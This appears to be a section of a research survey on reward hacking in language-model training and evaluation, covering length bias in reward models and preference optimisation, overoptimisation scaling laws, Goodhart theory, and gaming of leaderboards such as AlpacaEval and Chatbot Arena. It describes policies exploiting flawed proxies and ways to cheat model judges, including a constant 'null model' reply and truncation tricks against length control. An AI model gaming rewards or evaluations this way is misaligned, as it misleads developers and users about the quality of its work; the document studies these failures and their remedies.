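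Most tests would miss such failures because they score a fixed set of answers, while training leads the policy to write answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can always tell a successful repair from one that moves the bias to another feature or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true score of every answer. The same repaired reward model can help one starting policy and harm another. They recommend training or selecting answers with the repaired model, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with all the evidence needed. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. One of the five was the method that Fein and several of the same researchers had proposed, which failed on one of five reward models.

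### Correcting preference optimisation directly

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, by making it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. It still has a reward, though an implicit one, equal to

β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / probability under the starting model),

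where a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

This method can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used two standard datasets in which the preferred answers were on average only 5 and 8 per cent longer than the rejected ones. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. This fits the pattern of extremal Goodhart, because raters had never compared answers of that length and nobody had checked whether they would like them.

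The correction adds α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) to the difference in implicit rewards before the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. Before any training, the implicit rewards are equal, so ordinary DPO gives the preferred answer a 50 per cent chance. The corrected version gives it 62 per cent, because length already explains part of the choice. This higher probability reduces the weight of the update from 0.5 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is instead 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62, so the policy learns more from cases where people preferred the shorter answer.

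Park and colleagues found that this brought lengths much closer to the starting model's. With β held fixed, GPT-4's judgements of quality didn't change significantly. When policies with the same average length were compared, which is fairer, the corrected ones won more often, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short with a large β, but only by preventing the policy from learning much. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened output by 10 to 40 per cent and improved performance.

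Park and colleagues' version uses the same α for every question, so it penalises a long answer equally whether or not the question needs one. If a developer chooses α using GPT-4's judgements of which answers are better, GPT-4's bias towards longer answers also affects the choice.

### Do people want longer answers?

Some of the growth in length may be a real gain, since people may choose fuller answers because they are more helpful. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried AI systems that answered questions about their health. Those who got long answers tended to scan them and often missed the questions the system asked in return, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. The study was small, and people's stated preferences don't always match what helps them.

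Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of information and length by comparing GPT-4's ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers repeated three times, which adds length but no information, won less than half the time, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. More detailed answers won more often than the ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. These results suggest that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, and that obvious padding doesn't help.

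However, the judge was also GPT-4, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people judge answers. Hu and colleagues also measured information by how unpredictable the text was given the question, so a surprising but useless remark counted as information. And a policy under optimisation pressure is more likely to add material that looks helpful, such as a sensible caveat the reader didn't need, than to paste its answer three times.

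*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested how the length of an explanation affected people's trust in a language model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rater influenced in this way would sincerely reward the longer explanation even though it hadn't helped them judge the answer. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) classed about 18 per cent of the content of language models' answers as irrelevant and another 21 per cent as information beyond the minimal answer, which only some readers would want.

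Better rating instructions might help. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements, raters score verbosity relative to what the question requires, so two answers of the same length can receive different scores. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead train the reward model on generated pairs of answers designed to separate quality from wordiness. Such pairs supply what the invented example lacked, provided that whoever rewrites the answers can change their length without changing their quality.

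Shortening an answer often changes how useful it is. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five language models with and without a stored note that the user prefers short answers, and checked whether the answers contained facts critical to the user's decision. With the note, the models were 14 percentage points more likely to leave out a critical item. At equal length the difference was only 3 points, so most of the loss came from brevity itself. The models dropped optional items more readily than critical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, while the share of critical items it included fell from 88 to 70 per cent and the share of optional items from 45 to 23 per cent. The note is an instruction, not a change to the reward, so a length penalty in training might have a different effect. But a reader making a medical or financial decision would presumably accept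 a lot of padding to avoid losing almost a fifth of the critical facts.

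## An experiment in which the true score is known

Nobody can directly measure how useful an answer was to its reader, so researchers who study preference training rely on judges who may themselves favour long answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by choosing a goal they could compute. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the truth. This gold score stands in for the human judge, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, serve as proxies.

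The rest of the experiment resembled ordinary RLHF. A version of GPT-3 generated pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing and trained the proxies on the remainder. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score, which the optimiser had no access to. Taking the same measurements with human judges would have been very expensive.

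The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. The other method is the reinforcement learning already described, which changes the model.

### Measuring the distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against optimisation pressure, which they measured by how far each method had moved the policy, using the KL divergence from the previous section. For each answer from the optimised policy, the calculation uses the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimised policy's answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy gives only answers from the best 1 in 55 that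 the starting policy would have written, in the same relative proportions as before, it has moved log 55, or about 4 nats.

Best-of-n sampling is a little less strict than keeping the top 1 in n. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a u below t only if all n of them do, which happens with probability tⁿ, so its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. A single answer has a density of 1, so this is also the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, which gives

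KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound on the distance. If a model can give only two answers, with equal probability, selection can at most make it always give the better one. That is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are taken. The formula gives 4 nats for 147 samples and keeps growing as samples are added. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which is usual for long answers. For one-line answers and tens of thousands of samples, it may overstate the distance.

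### The two curves

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Gains are measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy's average set to 0. The constant a describes the benefit of optimisation, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

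As an invented example, let a = 1 and b = 0.25. Under best-of-n sampling the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples, with a gain of a² / 4b = 1. It returns to its starting level at d = a / b = 4. (One of the paper's captions gives a / 2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
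|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and the loss from moderate overshooting is small. But in the real experiment the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen no sign that the gold score had peaked.

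For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = a / b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are also invented values, the gold score reaches 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to 0 at about 55 nats. Whatever the constants, the curve returns to its starting level at 2.72 times the distance d of the peak, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n, so the decline is more gradual. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

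Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the gold scores followed the curve. This is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had, since a flexible enough formula can fit almost any data.

KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same improvement, probably because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In other work, on tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n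 sampling would need about 60,000 samples to move that far.

### What raised the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, they could keep *a* fixed and let only *b* fall as the proxy grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

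A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score. The experiment covered only these two sizes, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

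Surprisingly, the KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its only benefit was to stop the policy earlier on the same curve. Prasann Singhal and his co-authors, by contrast, credited a KL penalty with making their length-only reward work. The findings may be compatible, since that penalty could also have helped by limiting how far the policy moved. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could depend on the training settings.

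They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, two rounds would double both the peak gain, from 1.36 to 2.72, and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers did not test this, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

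The chief limitation is that the gold score itself comes from a model. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the answer that the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and out of 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a wrong answer above the correct one. This riddle doesn't follow the average trend, but it shows that a policy's gold score can rise without its answers improving. The proxies also resemble the gold model in design and may share some of its mistakes. If they do, people's opinion of the answers could start to fall before the gold score does.

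### When the goal levels off and when it falls

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. With bell-curve noise, the case in the opening section, the true reward also keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

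El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. A bell curve has a light tail, because large errors quickly become extremely rare. A power law has a heavy tail, because doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume at first that the error is independent of the goal, then keep only the options with the highest measured scores.

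| Goal | Error | Result of stricter and stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Among the top options, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

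They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. To see how a power law can cause harm, suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, a page's score is its quality plus an error, and an editor accepts only pages that score at least 10. A worthless page needs an error of at least 10 and a perfect page an error of at least 9. If the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x²·⁵, the perfect page is 30 per cent more likely to be accepted. If the editor raises the threshold to 100, the errors needed are 100 and 99, and the advantage shrinks to 2.5 per cent. The editor is now choosing almost entirely by error, and the average quality of accepted pages drops back towards that of a random page.

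Selecting too strictly can be counterproductive even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide for errors of this kind, that this can happen when selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent, even with a correlation of 0.99. The outcome can be worse still if the error depends on the goal. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. With enough selection, the expected value of the goal then falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that aren't independent of the goal.

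A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the starting policy and being no more useful. Suppose that one answer in a million from the starting policy gets 10,000 points by mistake. A new policy could give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.006 nats. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results.

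Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models and found that their rewards looked light-tailed, at least on text written by a language model. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If Gao and colleagues' proxies were similar, heavy tails probably don't explain why the gold score fell. It more likely fell because the errors depend on the kind of answer, as Kwa and colleagues think they do for reward models in practice.

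### More samples and fewer correct answers

Researchers can measure that dependence directly on problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have scores that follow bell curves, with correct answers higher on average but wrong ones more spread out, a correct answer usually scores highest among a few samples. With very many samples, the greater spread of the wrong answers produces the top score, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. This decline doesn't require heavy tails, because the error varies more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

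The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this gives about 260 samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, it gives nearly 3,000. So a developer would need to know the spread of the scores quite precisely to choose a safe number of samples in advance.

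Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The researchers also propose a stopping rule that works without knowing which answers are correct. As samples arrive, a program fits two bell curves to their scores, treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops if the formula predicts that more samples will hurt. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation in cases where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. It doesn't improve accuracy where more samples keep helping, and it could fail badly if wrong answers score higher on average.

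*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines another response, making the selection less strict. Its soft version of best-of-n lets developers control more finely how strongly the choice favours high scores.

### Stopping before the fall

Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the proxy contains no random noise. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

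Their explanation is geometrical, and the writer from the opening section, who has one working day, can illustrate it. Suppose that only the time she spends testing the recipe helps readers, but the proxy is her testing time plus twice the time she spends adding words. She starts with a tenth of the day on each and the rest idle. The most direct way to raise the proxy is to increase both, with writing time growing twice as fast. Testing time therefore rises until the day is full, at 37 per cent testing and 63 per cent writing. After that she can raise the proxy only by replacing testing with writing, so testing falls to nothing. Larger environments have many such limits, and each one that training reaches can turn it away from the goal.

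Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward as a vector in the space of possible behaviour. A designer who knows the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward should stop training once the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the writer's case, the angle is about 63 degrees and the threshold is 2. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit until the day is full and by 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops her when the day is full, which is the best point on her path.

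The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle would suffer, even though most of the others would still improve. The designer also has to estimate the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small. Calculating the change in behaviour exactly is impractical in a large system. The method makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

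### Training runs in 2026

Recent language models still show the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, checked answers against the criteria and supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. It is a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much.

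On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The gold score comes from a stronger judge, which can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could.

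Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion is not rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score on the scientific questions from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent. But without the remedy, the same model had earlier peaked at 67.5 per cent. Stopping near that peak would have given a higher score than the remedy did, provided that the developer could afford to run the stronger judge to find it.

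Two other projects compared answers with known correct ones, so no judge's taste was involved. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a model that earned points for searching, giving citations and following a format. Its training score reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent a later collapse, which the account attributes to the structure of the reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a legal model's answers 86 words longer and added citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, so a developer who expected a long safe period before the peak would have checked too late.

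Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that direct preference optimisation and related methods deteriorate similarly when the policy moves far from its starting point.

A single true score can also hide a failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots in a simulator, where the researchers could see exactly what happened. The robots' overall success rate rose during training, but one kind of mistake became more common. Stopping training when the success rate began to fall would not have caught this problem.

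## Longer answers on automatic leaderboards

Developers also use proxies to compare finished models. Leaderboards don't change the models they rank, so the optimisation pressure comes from developers, who can train, prompt or select models to rank highly and gain publicity. When a question has no single correct answer, a language model or voters from the public judge the responses, and both can favour longer ones.

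### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval began as a quick test for Alpaca, a small chat model from Stanford. It contains 805 instructions typical of what people typed into Alpaca's public demonstration. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50 per cent against itself.

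*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the automatic judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

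To show how easily the score moved, Dubois and colleagues tested models with no special instruction, a request for "as much detail as possible", and a request to be concise but keep all the necessary information. Each cell of the table gives the win rate in per cent, followed by the rate after a correction for length.

| Model | Brief | Ordinary | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
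| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4 Turbo's score. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored almost the same without special instructions, but asking Claude for more detail put it almost nine points ahead.

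### Predicting the result at equal length

The second figure in each cell comes from length control, a statistical correction that estimates what a score would be if lengths were equal. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's past decisions:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction),

where logistic is the function that the Bradley-Terry formula uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The model term measures how much better the tested model is than the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The function tanh flattens out towards 1, so doubling an already large difference adds little. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others.

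The calculation has three steps.

1. Using the results of all models, estimate how difficult each instruction is.
2. Fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the scores of the others.
3. Set the length difference to zero, predict the judge's preference on every instruction and average the predictions.

Suppose that on one instruction the model term is −0.3, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.46), or 61 per cent. The corrected score leaves out the length term, which gives logistic(−0.3), or 43 per cent, so the model is rated slightly worse than the baseline even though the judge would probably have preferred its longer answer.

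The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the prompt, though Claude 2.1 still gained five points from being wordy. Before the correction, a Mistral model that returned the best of 16 samples led GPT-4 by 34.9 to 23.6 per cent, with answers almost twice as long. Afterwards, GPT-4 led by 38.1 to 30.0 per cent. The largest falls in rank were among openly available models trained on human preferences, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias.

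Rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, also improved, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although an increase of this size could be chance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the judge favoured longer answers more strongly than the voters did. It doesn't prove that the rankings reflect quality better, because the votes weren't corrected for length and voters also favour longer answers.

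The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent but the corrected one was 25.9. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary one.

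Length control also can't detect answers that win for reasons unrelated to length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other tests that use language models as judges. Anybody who read the replies would notice that they answered nothing, but according to the paper, a dishonest developer could use a language model to write replies that are harder to spot.

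Ordinary models can also score better with a model judge without improving in other respects. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between model judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human judges avoid some of the model judge's weaknesses, but they still prefer longer answers. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

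In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, went through its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude's habit of refusing slightly too many requests. In August that year, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) announced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a regression much like AlpacaEval's. For length, the extra term is

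γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the combined length makes a 20-token difference count for much more between short answers than between long ones. The fraction is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. Three similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The Arena uses one γ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each.

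Style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard questions. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

Longer answers also did better on a second leaderboard based on human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks its users to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

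### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement promoted Llama 4 Maverick partly by citing a score of 1417 on the Arena. That score came from an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the announcement and statements by both sides in the dispute that followed.

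The Arena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters. The Arena tightened its policies, added the public version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reproduces a post that put it in 32nd place.

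In a podcast interview that Willison quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He concluded that such benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta should pay more attention to what users of its products want. The two sides therefore agreed that Meta had optimised a model for votes, and disagreed mainly about whether calling it an "experimental chat version" was sufficient disclosure.

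The Arena then extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. Chen, Chiang and Li report in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that this lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 and raised Claude 3.7. They caution that a positive tone may sometimes go with a better answer.

Correcting for style doesn't address another advantage that developers had. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises undisclosed private testing on the Arena and the selective publication of scores. A developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even if voters are fair, which is another example of regressional Goodhart. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

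In September 2025 the Arena began labelling scores from anonymous pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public model. Developers may still test several versions under code names. If a developer releases the version it tested, the new votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but not any advantage gained by training for length or charm.

### Length on leaderboards in 2026

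The Arena still uses style control. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model suits the site partly because it can include extra features to control for style. In 2026 andreferretti, a user on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model was missing from the style-controlled text table, and the Arena updated the table.

Arena doesn't apply this correction to every leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned its AI search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes differently there than in chat. In May 2026, after starting to count votes from contests that interrupt an existing conversation, Arena corrected for two more biases. In these contests voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking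 to had an advantage.

Since June 2026 the Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks, using what happens during the work, such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the model to try again. Length matters less directly here, but the new measures have also needed changes. A score for responding to correction originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. The Arena changed the formula at the end of September.

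Model judges no longer all favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but, by design, no better. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two figures are hard to distinguish from zero. Newer reward models also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers.

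Formatting swayed most of these judges more than length did. In a sample of 30 pairs with the same content, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A leaderboard that corrects only for length would not remove this larger bias.

Developers can instruct a judge to ignore superficial features or train it on examples that counteract length bias. *CARE* (2026) reviews both approaches and warns that combining several judges can compound their biases in ways that corrections to each one miss. Collecting more judgements would make a biased result more precise without removing the bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed older MT-Bench results with GPT-4 as the judge and estimated a length effect of 0.163, with a 95 per cent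 interval from 0.058 to 0.268. On that estimate, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 54 per cent of the time against an equally good answer.

### When better answers are longer

Katoch and colleagues conclude that the judge prefers longer answers regardless of quality, but a regression on existing answers can't establish that. If an answer is longer because it includes a step the other missed, the judge may be rewarding that step. The regression will still attribute part of the win to length, and the correction will remove that part. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example that when a model sets out its reasoning, its answer can be both longer and more likely to be correct.

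Both regressions fit a separate strength for each model, so their estimates of the effect of length don't simply reflect strong models writing more on average. The estimates come from variation in length between individual answers. But a model may write more when it has more useful information to include. Liu (2026) examines contests between closely matched models in a set of 140,000 Arena votes. Matching helps rule out differences in overall ability, but it can't show whether a particular long answer was also more informative.

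AlpacaEval's prompt experiment has the same weakness, even though it compares a model with itself. The earlier test of a stored preference for short answers showed that brevity can make models omit facts that matter to the user. Part of GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 50 to 22.9 per cent when told to be brief may therefore reflect worse answers, and the corrected score of 41.9 may be too high.

This choice can substantially change a model's rank. When Scale AI corrected for people's tendency to prefer answers that took longer to load, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. The correction removed a bias if voters took the delay as a sign of care, but it removed some deserved credit if the extra thinking improved the answers. Scale AI found that thinking helped mainly on harder questions, so the correction may be fair for casual chat but unfair for difficult work.

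More information doesn't always make an answer better, however. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests judges that compare answers about images. More informative answers are usually longer, and the judges often chose them even when they were wrong. The judges' accuracy was above 65 per cent when the more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of cases, but little better than chance when that share was raised to half.

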